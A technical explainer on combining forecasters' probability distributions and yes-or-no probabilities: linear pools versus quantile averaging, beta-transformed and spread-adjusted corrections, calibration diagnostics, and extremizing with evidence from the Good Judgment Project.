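Suppose three forecasters always state standard deviations of 7.4 points, for a variance of 55, and their disagreement, D, averages 20. If their typical errors are also 7.4 points, both methods produce pooled forecasts that are too wide. Quantile averaging gives the right width if their typical errors are 8.7 points, and the linear pool does if they are 9.7. The two methods' variances are equally far off when the forecasters' mean squared error exceeds their stated variance by 1.5D, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9.2 points.

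Quantile averaging is the safer choice when the members have a good record, or when they are statistical models whose variances come from fitting past errors. The linear pool is safer when there is reason to think the members are substantially overconfident, as human experts often are. It is also safer when missing an extreme outcome would do much more harm than preparing for one that never comes. When the members agree, the two methods give nearly the same forecast.

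In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler suggest that the shape of the quantile average can make up for its narrowness when the linear pool is already overconfident. *CALQA* (2026) reports that earlier work found averaged quantiles can be overconfident, but that averaged interval endpoints from the M4 forecasting competition were mostly too wide. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that taking the median of the cumulative probabilities gives a sharper forecast than the linear pool, and a better calibrated one if the experts are independent and well calibrated.

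### Adjusting the members' spread

Once enough questions have resolved, one can estimate the right width from past forecasts and outcomes. Postprocessing means fitting a correction to this record and applying it to new forecasts. The fitted correction also shows how far the pool was off and in which direction. If a parameter value of 1 leaves the pool unchanged, this error is measured by the difference between the estimate and 1.

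The *spread-adjusted linear pool* has one such parameter, c. Meteorologists introduced a special case of it after noticing that pools of well-calibrated temperature forecasts were too wide, and Gneiting and Ranjan generalised it. If member i's distribution has median μᵢ, and Fᵢ⁰ is the same distribution shifted so that its median is zero, the formula is

G(y) = w₁F₁⁰((y − μ₁)/c) + … + wₖFₖ⁰((y − μₖ)/c).

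This multiplies every member's standard deviation by c and leaves the medians unchanged. Setting c below 1 narrows the pool, setting it above 1 widens the pool, and c = 1 gives the ordinary linear pool.

The adjustment acts only on the within-forecaster variance. For A, B and C the pool's variance becomes 67 + 55c², so c = 0.78 reduces the standard deviation from 11.0 to 10.0 points. The standard deviation stays above about 8.2 even as c approaches zero, because the disagreement among the forecasters remains. The method also can't correct a bias that all the members share. Gneiting and Ranjan use such a case to prove that the spread-adjusted pool is not flexible enough in general. If every member is far too high, almost all the PITs lie below one half for any c, so their variance can't reach 1/12.

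The parameter c describes how the members' widths would have to change to correct the pool, so c = 0.78 does not imply that the members' own distributions were 28% too wide. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the outcome is the sum of random noise, one signal that all three forecasters observe, and three signals that each reach only one forecaster. Every forecaster issues the correct distribution given the signals they observe. After 500 cases, the estimate of c is 0.78 even though every member is calibrated.

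### The beta-transformed linear pool

Gneiting and Ranjan's other correction works on the pool's cumulative probabilities. The *beta-transformed linear pool* is

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y)),

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The beta family is a flexible set of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With α = β = 1 it is the uniform distribution, and the formula gives back the linear pool.

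The parameters are easy to interpret because they describe the shape of the pool's PIT histogram. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) shows that the best possible transformation is the cumulative distribution of the pool's PITs. If 34% of past outcomes had a PIT of 0.4 or less, the corrected forecast should have a cumulative probability of 34% wherever the pool has 40%. When the weights are fixed, estimating α and β by maximum likelihood is the same as fitting a beta distribution to the past PITs.

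- Equal parameters above 1 describe a humped histogram, so the raw pool was too wide.
- Equal parameters below 1 describe a U-shaped histogram, so the raw pool was too narrow.
- If α is larger than β, outcomes tended to fall in the upper part of the forecast distribution, so the pool was too low. If β is larger, it was too high.

When both parameters equal s, the PIT variance of the fitted distribution is 1/(8s + 4). The variance is 1/12 at s = 1, 0.0625 at s = 1.5 and 0.125 at s = 0.5.

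Suppose that a fit to a panel's past forecasts has given α = β = 2. The transformation is then B(u) = 3u² − 2u³. The linear pool of A, B and C gave a probability of 34% to a score at or below 55, and the corrected probability is 3 × 0.34² − 2 × 0.34³, or 27%. A score of 75 had a PIT of 0.91 under the raw pool, and the corrected PIT is 0.98. Probabilities below one half go down and those above it go up, which narrows the distribution. (The same operation on the probability of a yes-or-no event is a form of extremizing.)

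Solving 3u² − 2u³ = 0.25 gives u = 0.326, so the corrected 25th percentile is the raw pool's 32.6th percentile, a score of about 55. The table shows the other percentiles, along with the opposite correction (both parameters equal to ½) and the quantile average.

| | 5th percentile | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 42 | 52 | 60 | 68 | 78 |
| After a transformation with α = β = 2 | 47 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 73 |
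| After a transformation with α = β = ½ | 34 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 86 |
| Quantile averaging | 48 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 72 |

The fitted beta parameters also imply the raw pool's coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside its intervals. If both parameters equal 2, 69% of outcomes fall between the pool's quartiles, compared with 50% for a calibrated pool, and nearly 99% fall inside its central 90% interval. If both equal ½, the figures are 33% and 71%.

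On this question, the corrected pool with α = β = 2 is almost identical to the quantile average, but the two would differ if the forecasters agreed. If A, B and C had all given quartiles of 55, 60 and 65, quantile averaging would have kept those values, while the beta transformation would have moved the outer quartiles to about 57 and 63. The transformation depends only on the pool's cumulative probabilities, so it applies the same correction whether the pool's width came from disagreement or from the members' own uncertainty.

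In the simulation with three calibrated forecasters, Gneiting and Ranjan fitted every pool, including its weights, to 500 cases and tested it on 500 new ones. The results were as follows.

| | PIT variance | Typical standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The three members | 0.081 to 0.086 | 1.73 to 1.79 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 |
| Spread-adjusted pool, c = 0.78 | 0.081 | 1.62 |
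| Beta-transformed pool, α = 1.49, β = 1.44 | 0.084 | 1.57 |

The linear pool is wider than any of its members, although it uses more information than any of them. The typical error of its mean, calculated from the simulation's equations, is 1.56, so the pool's standard deviation is about a quarter too large. Both corrections remove most of the excess. Gneiting and Ranjan also report that fits to real temperature forecasts and stock returns gave corrections in the same direction.

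They prove that the beta-transformed pool is *flexibly dispersive*. This means, roughly, that for any fixed set of members and any continuous outcome distribution on the same range of values, some choice of parameters makes the PIT variance exactly 1/12. The linear pool lacks this property because it cannot correct the dispersion when every member is too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) infers that the beta-transformed pool will therefore be calibrated, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, because a PIT variance of 1/12 is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. For example, Wu and Griffin note that no beta distribution can match a PIT histogram with several peaks. They use a more flexible curve, made of separate segments, that can match one.

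### Ensemble model output statistics

Neither correction so far indicates whether a panel's disagreement is informative, in the sense that its errors are larger on questions where its members disagree more. Meteorologists have a method that measures this directly. In *ensemble model output statistics*, which Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

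mean a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ and variance c + dS².

Here X₁ to Xₘ are the members' point forecasts, S² is the variance among them, and c and d cannot be negative. This c is a variance and is unrelated to the c of the spread-adjusted pool. The coefficients in the mean correct bias and give more weight to more useful members. The method needs only one number from each member, so it would also suit a survey that asked for best guesses.

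The coefficient d measures how closely the size of the errors follows the ensemble's spread. If the two are unrelated, the estimate of d is close to zero and the forecast has the same width every time. A linear pool corresponds to d = 1, because its variance is the members' own variance plus all of their disagreement, while quantile averaging ignores disagreement and corresponds to d = 0. Estimating d from past questions is therefore a way to choose between the two methods, at least when the members' own variances do not change much from question to question.

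Knüppel and Krüger give a theoretical reason to expect a low value. They prove that disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the pooled mean when the members' means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased, and the weights minimise the squared error. These conditions are strict, and disagreement can predict error when they don't hold. For example, suppose one forecaster is very accurate, another is poor, and both have equal weight. When they disagree strongly, the pooled mean is far from the accurate forecaster's answer, and so probably far from the outcome.

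Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the method with a forecast of air pressure at an airport in British Columbia on 25 May 2000, using a five-member ensemble and the previous 40 days of data. They estimated d as 0.00 and c as 5.74, so the forecast's standard deviation was 2.4 millibars regardless of the ensemble's spread. Over those 40 days, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error was only 0.11. From January to June it was 0.33, so a fit to a different period could have suggested that spread was informative.

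In the same example, one member had a weight of −0.16, so the combined forecast goes down when that member's forecast goes up. Three of the five members had started from the same American centre's data, and the correlations between their forecasts were 0.93 to 0.97. When members are this similar, small changes in the data can shift the weights a lot, and a negative weight is not evidence that a member was wrong. The same would happen with panelists whose forecasts follow each other closely. Gneiting and colleagues also tried a version that rules out negative weights and found it equally accurate. If the members are exchangeable, one can simply use their average.

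The estimate also depends on which score the fit optimises. Maximum likelihood penalises extreme misses heavily, and in these data it produced forecasts that were too wide. For temperature, intervals that should have contained 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7%. Gneiting and colleagues instead minimised the continuous ranked probability score, which brought coverage down to 68.6%. This score takes the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative curve and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and adds it up over all possible values.

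### Few outcomes and ambiguous causes

All of these corrections need resolved questions, and a weather service has far more of them than a panel of forecasters. The 40 days in the air pressure example contain roughly 6,000 observations, although those from neighbouring stations are not independent. Gneiting and colleagues found that fitting to fewer than 30 days made the forecasts too narrow, while extending the period beyond 45 days made them gradually worse, probably because the models' biases changed with the seasons.

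The fitted parameter is imprecise when there are few outcomes. If a pool is calibrated and one fits a beta transformation with α = β to n independent outcomes, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.2/√n. With 20 outcomes this is 0.27, so estimates of 0.75 or 1.25 would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 500 outcomes.

A correction fitted to noise can also make the forecasts worse. Wu and Griffin show that the average improvement in the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the density that a forecast gives to the outcome) equals the distance of the PIT distribution from uniform minus its distance from the fitted curve. A nearly calibrated pool therefore has little to gain from any correction, and a curve that fits worse than the uniform distribution lowers the score. For example, the transformation with α = β = 2 raises the density at the outcome by about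 13% on average if it matches the PIT distribution exactly, but lowers it by about 19% on average if the pool was already calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that the plain linear pool may be the best choice where data are scarce, despite its theoretical faults.

More data do not help if the fault changes over time. Wu and Griffin observe that a transformation fitted once corrects the average fault over the fitting period, so it is wrong whenever the current fault differs from that average. If a panel was too narrow in its early years and too wide later, the estimates could be close to 1 and hide both problems. Wu and Griffin's method updates the transformation after each outcome, which requires a steady supply of outcomes.

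Finally, fitted parameters do not identify the cause of a fault. Suppose the estimates of α and β are both about 1.5, which means a PIT variance of about 0.063. The forecasters may all be giving the same distribution, with a standard deviation a quarter too large. Or there may be two calibrated forecasters whose PITs have a correlation of 0.5, in which case the excess width comes entirely from pooling. The transformed pool would be nearly the same in both cases, but the forecasters should narrow their distributions only in the first.

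The members' own PITs can distinguish between these explanations if someone has kept the individual forecasts. Their variance is about 0.064 in the first case and 1/12 in the second. If the problem lies in the members' forecasts, correcting them before pooling may be better. Gneiting and Ranjan see potential benefits when all the members are too narrow or too wide, or when their dispersion differs greatly, and some of their unpublished simulations partly support this.

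## Calibrated forecasters with overlapping information: a worked case

Even when every forecaster in a panel is calibrated, a rank histogram of their medians can suggest that the forecasts are too narrow while the probability integral transform (PIT) of their linear pool shows that the pool is too wide. A model with three forecasters is small enough to solve exactly, and it also shows how much information a pooled forecast leaves unused.

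### The model

Three people forecast a quantity Y, which is the sum of five independent parts:

Y = C + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + E.

All three forecasters see C. Only forecaster i sees Aᵢ, and nobody sees E. The three A's and E are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and C can have any distribution for most of the results. If Y were a benchmark score, C might stand for published results and trend lines, A₁ for what one forecaster knows about an unreleased system, and E for what nobody can know in advance.

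This is the simulation Gneiting and Ranjan used to test their corrections, except that they gave one private signal a coefficient of 1.1. It is also a simple case of the approach in *Partial Information Framework* (2015), which attributes all differences between forecasters to the information they use and describes the overlap in that information with a covariance matrix.

Forecaster 1 knows C + A₁ but not A₂, A₃ or E, whose variances add up to 3. Forecaster 1 reports the correct forecast given that knowledge, a normal distribution with mean C + A₁ and variance 3, written N(C + A₁, 3). The other two do the same with their own signals, so all three have uniform PITs. The forecasters are exchangeable with one another, since swapping their labels would change nothing, but not with the outcome.

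### Where the outcome falls among the medians

The medians are C + A₁, C + A₂ and C + A₃. The outcome is above all of them if these three differences are positive:

- Y minus the first median: A₂ + A₃ + E
- Y minus the second median: A₁ + A₃ + E
- Y minus the third median: A₁ + A₂ + E

Each difference has variance 3. Any two of them have two terms in common, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/3. For three normal variables with mean zero and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the probability that all are positive is 1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ)/(4π). The outcome is equally likely to be below all three medians, so it falls outside their range with probability

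2[1/8 + 3 arcsin(2/3)/(4π)] ≈ 0.60.

The four ranks have probabilities of about 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%. If the outcome were exchangeable with the medians, each rank would have a probability of 25%, by Bröcker and Kantz's counting argument, and only half of the outcomes would fall outside the range of the medians. The histogram is therefore U-shaped, which is usually taken to mean that the panel has too little spread.

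The U-shape arises because the outcome contains all three private signals while each median contains only one. Suppose C is 60 and the medians are 60.5, 61 and 61.5. The private signals are then 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3, so the best forecast is 63, higher than anyone's median. In this model, the best forecast lies outside the range of the medians half the time. The outcome lies outside that range 60% of the time because it also includes the unpredictable part E.

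The effect is much larger for a bigger panel with the same structure. With ten forecasters and ten private signals, the outcome falls outside the range of their medians about 61% of the time, compared with 18% under exchangeability.

The correlations alone would not have predicted this shape. Marzban and colleagues found that a U-shape appears when the members resemble each other more than they resemble the outcome. If C has variance 1, the medians have a correlation of 0.50 with each other and 0.63 with the outcome, so they resemble the outcome more. But that result assumes equal variances, and here the outcome has variance 5 and each median has variance 2. Rescaling the medians to the outcome's variance would reduce the share of outcomes outside the range to about 41% and produce a hump, so an analyst could get either shape from the same calibrated panel, depending on whether the medians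 are rescaled.

### The width of the pool

The equal-weight linear pool has a within-forecaster variance of 3. The between-forecaster variance depends on how far the three private signals lie from their average, and its expected value is 2/3. The pool's expected variance is therefore 3.67.

The pooled mean is C + (A₁ + A₂ + A₃)/3, so its error is ⅔(A₁ + A₂ + A₃) + E. Its mean squared error is 4/9 × 3 + 1, or 2.33. The pool's variance exceeds this by 1.33, which is twice the expected disagreement, as Knüppel and Krüger's result implies. The pool's standard deviation is about 1.9, while the root mean squared error of its mean is about 1.5.

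The PITs lead to the same conclusion. The PITs of any two forecasters have a correlation of (6/π)arcsin(1/3), or 0.65, which gives the pool a PIT variance of 0.064 instead of the 0.083 expected under calibration. The pool's central 90% intervals contain about 96% of outcomes. Quantile averaging produces a normal distribution with variance 3, which is also too wide but less so, with a PIT variance of 0.072 and 90% intervals that contain about 94% of outcomes.

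*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* proves that the factor of two holds not only for variances but for a family of scores, including the continuous ranked probability score, when one measures disagreement with the same score. In this model, the pool's average score would be 1.08 if its distribution were right. Its actual average is 0.88, and lower scores are better. Each forecaster averages 0.98, so the pool scores better than every member, even though only the members are calibrated.

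Disagreement also makes the pool's variance change from question to question, but it does not predict the pooled mean's squared error, as under the conditions of Knüppel and Krüger's proof. That error depends on E and the average of the private signals, and the differences between the signals carry no information about their average. The pool's variance is close to 3 when the forecasters agree and above 5 on about one question in 20, but its errors are no larger on those questions.

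With ten forecasters, the pool's expected variance is 10.9 and its mean squared error is 9.1. The variance is therefore 20% too large, compared with 57% for three forecasters. As a panel of this kind grows, its rank histogram gets further from flat, even though the pool's width gets closer to correct.

### What the medians leave out

Someone who knew C could subtract it from each median to recover the private signals. Adding these signals to C gives the forecast N(M₁ + M₂ + M₃ − 2C, 1), where the M's are the medians. In the example with medians of 60.5, 61 and 61.5, this forecast has a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of 1, while the linear pool has a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. Correcting only the pool's width would reduce its variance to 2.33 at best, because its mean would still be wrong.

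Without C, one has to estimate how much of what the medians have in common is a single piece of evidence that all three have counted. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the best forecast from the reported forecasts alone, assuming a joint normal distribution with mean zero. If C has variance v, the formula multiplies the average median by

3(v + 1)/(3v + 1).

Zero here is the value expected before seeing any evidence, so this is a form of extremizing for numerical forecasts. The multiplier is 3 when nothing is shared, because the private signals should be added up. It approaches 1 when C varies much more than the private signals, because the medians then mostly repeat C. With v = 1, the multiplier is 1.5 and the mean squared error falls from 2.33 to 2. The best use of the medians therefore achieves only a quarter of the improvement that knowing C would allow.

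Comparing variances across many questions shows how cautious the plain average is. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* notes that a reliable forecast uses more information the closer its distribution is to that of the outcomes. With v = 1, the outcomes have variance 5.

| Forecast of Y | Variance over many questions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster's median | 2.00 | 3.00 |
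| Average of the three medians | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 times the average | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| C plus all three private signals | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The average of the medians is more accurate than any single median but varies less. In the other three rows the two numbers add up to 5, as they must for a reliable forecast. For the average they add up to less than 5, because it gives each private signal a third of its proper weight.

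Gneiting and Ranjan draw the same distinction between the information in the forecasts and all the information behind them. They write that the information behind the forecasts is usually much richer, and quote earlier statisticians who say it is almost always out of reach because there is too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts cannot always say what their opinions rest on. All three obstacles apply to forecasts of AI progress.

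In this model, it would be enough to also ask each forecaster to predict the other two medians. Forecaster 1 knows nothing about A₂ or A₃ and so would answer C. Real forecasters would answer less precisely, since people rarely know which parts of their knowledge others share.

The possible gain depends on the case. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the best single forecaster had an average logarithmic score of −1.99 on new data, the linear pool −1.92, and both corrected pools −1.89 (higher is better). Someone who knew every signal would have averaged about −1.42, so correcting the width improved the linear pool's score by about 0.03 out of a possible 0.50.

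The example with daily stock returns shows the opposite. One forecast modelled changes in volatility and the other modelled short-term movements in the average return. On the test data, the linear pool scored 3.469, the corrected pools 3.470, and a single model that used both kinds of information 3.473, so a better combination could have added almost nothing to the score.

### When everyone knows the same things

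If all three forecasters see C and all three A's, each reports N(C + A₁ + A₂ + A₃, 1). As with the earlier panel whose members all observed X, the medians coincide, so every outcome lies outside their range even though the pool's PIT is uniform. The rank histogram therefore looks worst for the panel with the best forecast, since the pool's variance of 1 is the lowest anyone could achieve.

If E is removed instead, Y = C + A₁ + A₂ + A₃. Each forecaster again sees only C and their own signal, but their combined information now determines Y. Each correctly reports a variance of 2. The differences between the outcome and the medians have a correlation of ½, and all four ranks have a probability of 25%, so the rank histogram is flat. Yet the pool's expected variance is 2.67, twice its mean squared error of 1.33. A pool can therefore be too wide even when its members are calibrated and the rank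 histogram of their medians is flat.

### When the forecasters make the same mistake

In all of these cases the forecasters are calibrated. Suppose instead that they all misread the shared evidence C in the same way, as C + B, where B is an independent normal error with variance 3, and do not allow for this error. Each still reports a variance of 3, but the mean squared error of each median is now 6.

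Both diagnostics are now U-shaped. The outcome falls outside the range of the forecasters' medians 72% of the time, and the pool has a PIT variance of 0.101. The pool's expected variance is still 3.67, because a shared error does not add to disagreement, but its mean squared error has risen to 5.33. The individual forecasters have a PIT variance of 0.116, and their 90% intervals contain only about 76% of outcomes.

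The pool can look calibrated when the shared error is smaller. If B has variance 4/3, the pool's expected variance and its mean squared error are both 3.67, and its PIT variance is 0.084. Disagreement happens to widen the pool enough to cover the error that the forecasters ignored, although each of them is still overconfident.

The effect on the pool depends greatly on whether the mistakes are shared. Suppose each forecaster misreads C separately, with an independent error of variance 3, and again makes no allowance for it. The individual PITs have exactly the same distribution as when everyone shared one error of that variance. But separate errors partly cancel in the pooled mean, and they also increase disagreement among the forecasters. The pool's expected variance is 5.67 and its mean squared error is 3.33, so the pool is much too wide even though each forecaster is overconfident.

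### Reading the diagnostics together

The table collects these cases and adds the panel from the section on rank histograms in which each member saw the outcome plus an independent error and correctly allowed for that error. The PIT columns list variances, for which 0.083 is neutral. For the ranks, exchangeability would give 50%.

| Case | Individual PITs | Outcomes outside the three medians | PIT of the linear pool |
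|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and private information | flat, 0.083 | 60%, U | 0.064, hump |
| The same without E | flat, 0.083 | 50%, flat | 0.055, hump |
| Outcome seen with independent errors | flat, 0.083 | 25%, hump | 0.028, hump |
| All information shared | flat, 0.083 | 100%, U | 0.083, flat |
| Small shared error, ignored | U, 0.101 | 67%, U | 0.084, nearly flat |
| Large shared error, ignored | U, 0.116 | 72%, U | 0.101, U |
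| Large separate errors, ignored | U, 0.116 | 41%, hump | 0.062, hump |

If the individual forecasts are available, it is best to start with their PITs. These show whether the forecasters' own distributions have the right width, without any assumption about the rest of the panel. If the individual PITs are flat, any error in the pool's width comes from the pooling.

The next check is the PIT of the pool, which shows whether the published distribution should be narrower or wider. The individual PITs cannot show this, since the last two rows have identical individual PITs but need opposite corrections to the pool. For both kinds of PIT, the mean should be checked before the variance, because bias distorts the variance.

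Of the three diagnostics, the ranks among the medians should come last. In the table, a U-shape appears for pools that are too wide, about right and too narrow, so it cannot justify widening a pool, even when a survey has collected only medians and the other two diagnostics are unavailable.

Some causes produce the same results on all three diagnostics, however many questions have resolved. For example, if all three forecasters saw only C and reported N(C, 4), their results would match those of the panel that shared everything, although their forecasts would be twice as wide. Comparing the widths or scores of the forecasts easily distinguishes the two panels.

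A shared misreading is harder to distinguish from an underestimate of how unpredictable the world is. Suppose the forecasters read C correctly but all believe E has variance 1 when it has variance 4. The differences between the outcome and the medians then have the same joint distribution as with the large shared error, so every histogram is the same. Widening the forecasts is the right response to underestimating E's variance. It is also reasonable for a misreading that nobody can anticipate, but not for the predictable conditional bias that *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns about.

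The diagnostics also cannot distinguish private information from private noise. Suppose the forecasters all read the same evidence and have no private information. The correct reading of the evidence is T, but each median is T plus an independent error with variance 1. The outcome is T plus an unpredictable part with variance 2, and each forecaster correctly reports a variance of 3. The differences between the outcome and the medians again have variance 3 and covariance 2, so all three diagnostics match the first row of the table.

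The best way to combine the forecasts still differs between the two cases. With private information, the formula M₁ + M₂ + M₃ − 2C reduces the mean squared error from 2.33 to 1. With private noise, the same formula with T in place of C adds up the three errors and increases the mean squared error to 5. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses coin flips to make the general point that the best combination is undefined without an assumption about how the forecasters' information overlaps.

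Past outcomes can help distinguish private information from private noise only if someone has recorded an estimate of the common starting point, C or T. Suppose the average median is one point above that starting point. If the forecasters have private information, the outcome will on average be two points above the average median. If they have only private noise, it will on average be one point below the average median, at the starting point.

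## Pooled probabilities for yes-or-no events

Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip of the drawn coin, which comes up heads, and each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The right pooled forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

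In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Ville Satopää, Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar give the example of a coin that is either fair or two-headed. Before any flip, the odds that it is two-headed are 1 to 1. Each head doubles those odds, because a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads. Ten forecasters who each saw a different flip land heads would each give a probability of 2/3, although their combined evidence would justify 99.9%.

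The forecasts alone don't show which case applies, so anyone who pools them has to assume something about where they came from. Even knowing that the forecasters have independent information may not be enough. Suppose each of two people sees a different toss of a fair coin, and the question is whether the two tosses match. Both will say 50%, and someone who saw both tosses would know the answer. They would also both say 50% about an event that had nothing to do with the tosses, and then 50% would be the best pooled forecast too. (This is an extreme version of another example in the same paper.)

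### Different information or different errors

The previous section's model was a simple case of the *partial information framework*, in which calibrated forecasters disagree only because they use different information. The information they use may be less than what they have. *Partial Information Framework* illustrates this with 416 students who guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. The students all saw the same photographs but could base their guesses on different parts of them.

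The older *measurement error framework* assumes that the event has a true probability, which every forecaster tries to estimate and gets slightly wrong. If the errors are independent, the natural remedy is to average the forecasts as probabilities, log odds, or probits. The probit of p is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so the probit of 50% is 0 and that of 70% is 0.52.

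All these averages lie between the lowest and the highest forecast, so none of them could turn two forecasts of 2/3 into 4/5. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also find the error explanation implausible, since it requires everyone to apply the same procedure to the same data while making many small mistakes. Their objection is fair for strangers with different sources, weaker for colleagues who have discussed a question at length, and weaker still for repeated runs of one computer program.

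Under partial information, a pooled forecast can be judged against two standards. The *oracular* forecast uses all the information the forecasters used. The *revealed* forecast is the best forecast possible from their stated probabilities, given how their information overlaps. For the two people who each saw one toss, the oracular forecast is 0% or 100%, but the revealed forecast is 50%, because each would have said 50% whatever they saw.

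### The right amount of extremizing

Extremizing a pooled probability usually means moving it away from 50%. To work out how far to move it, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use a model in which an event happens if many small pieces of evidence, each positive or negative, add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Without any evidence, the probability is 50%.

In the symmetric case, each of N forecasters uses a share δ of the total information, and any two of them have a proportion λ of that share in common. The revealed forecast then multiplies the average probit by

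γ√((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

The factor γ generalizes the previous section's multiplier, 3(v + 1)/(3v + 1), to any number of forecasters. The square root accounts for the group having less remaining uncertainty than any one member, since it knows more. The table shows the best pooled forecast when two forecasters both say 70%.

| Overlap between the two | Each uses 10% of the information | Each uses 40% |
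|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 97% |
| Half | 76% | 79% |
| Nine tenths | 71% | 71% |
| Complete | 70% | 70% |

Adding forecasters helps much less when their information overlaps heavily. If ten people each use 10% of the information and all say 70%, the best forecast is 84% when the overlap is one half and 72% when it is nine tenths.

The model also supports extremizing in general. Unless all forecasters use the same information, the oracular forecast is more likely than not to be more extreme than the average probit, in the same direction. On a particular question, though, the unshared evidence may point the other way.

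One can estimate δ and λ without knowing any outcomes, because well-informed forecasters tend to give probabilities far from 50%, and forecasters with similar information tend to give similar answers. But this approach assumes the forecasters are calibrated. People who are merely overconfident also give extreme probabilities, and the model would treat them as well informed.

### Evidence from the Good Judgment Project

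Most of the evidence on extremizing comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events and scored their forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

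*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) analysed the first year, when 1,973 people answered an average of 47 questions each, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers pooled the forecasts and raised the odds to a power a, which is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. With a = 2.43, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 89%. They chose the value of a that gave the best average Brier score over 80 yes-or-no questions. Forecasters had rated their own expertise on each question, so the researchers could compare the more expert half with the less expert half.

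| Forecasters | Pool | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved all four pools, and the less expert forecasters' extremized mean had the best score. The gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers fitted and tested each exponent on the same questions. The exponents have standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.8. Leaving out one question at a time gave standard deviations of only 0.03 to 0.09, but those fits share nearly all their data, so the usual conversion to standard errors multiplies them by about nine. The evidence for exponents above 1 is therefore reasonably good, but the difference between the two groups could be partly chance.

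Baron and colleagues first thought that noise near the ends of the scale explained the need for extremizing. If the right answer is 99%, an error can raise a forecast by at most one point but can lower it by far more, so the mean will be too low. This noise should not affect the median, so they were puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median too.

Their explanation is that each forecaster holds back to allow for information they lack. This is correct for an individual but too cautious for the group, because some members have the missing information. In a simulation with both effects, the best exponent for the median was exactly 1/c, where c is the factor by which forecasters shrink their log odds. The fitted exponents of 1.78 and 2.34 would then mean that the more expert group shrank its log odds to 56% of their full-information value and the less expert group to 43%. The mean's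 extra exponent measures noise, which was 2.47 and 2.98 on the log-odds scale. An error of 2.47 multiplies or divides the odds by about 12.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their own formula on 44 superforecasters, whom the project had selected for their accuracy in the first year. The test covered 123 events from the second year, of which 23 happened, with an average of 24 forecasts per event. They estimated δ and λ separately for each event, without using outcomes. The average probability had a Brier score of 0.132, the average probit 0.128, and the revealed forecast 0.123. About half of the improvement came from averaging probits instead of probabilities. They present the test as an illustration of the method, and the difference of 0.005 between the revealed forecast and the average probit is small for 123 events.

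They also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing. They attribute this to the members knowing a great deal and sharing it, so that each forecast was already close to the oracular one. The sharing must matter more than the amount of knowledge, because in their model greater knowledge calls for more extremizing if the overlap stays the same.

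### Shared evidence and the base rate

Extremizing as described so far moves the average away from 50%, which makes little sense for events that rarely happen. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, define it as moving the average further from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so raising a rain forecast there from 30% to 40% makes it more extreme, even though it moves closer to 50%.

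In their account, extremizing corrects for double-counting the base rate. Each forecast gives some weight to the base rate, and averaging the forecasts keeps that weight, even though the combined evidence justifies less. But evidence that forecasters share can also be counted more than once, and correcting for that can move the pooled forecast back towards the base rate.

One of their examples shows this with loans. Every default rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, so the initial forecast is 50%. Two experts each see what happened to two past loans. An expert who has seen two defaults should give the next loan a 75% chance of default, and one who has seen a single default should give it 50%. The average of these two forecasts is 62.5%.

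- If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the best forecast is 4/6, or 67%.
- If one loan was common to both, it must have defaulted, because the first expert saw nothing but defaults. It was therefore also the second expert's only default. Two of the three loans defaulted, and the best forecast is 3/5, or 60%.

The first answer is more extreme than the average and the second is less extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues call the second case *anti-extremizing*.

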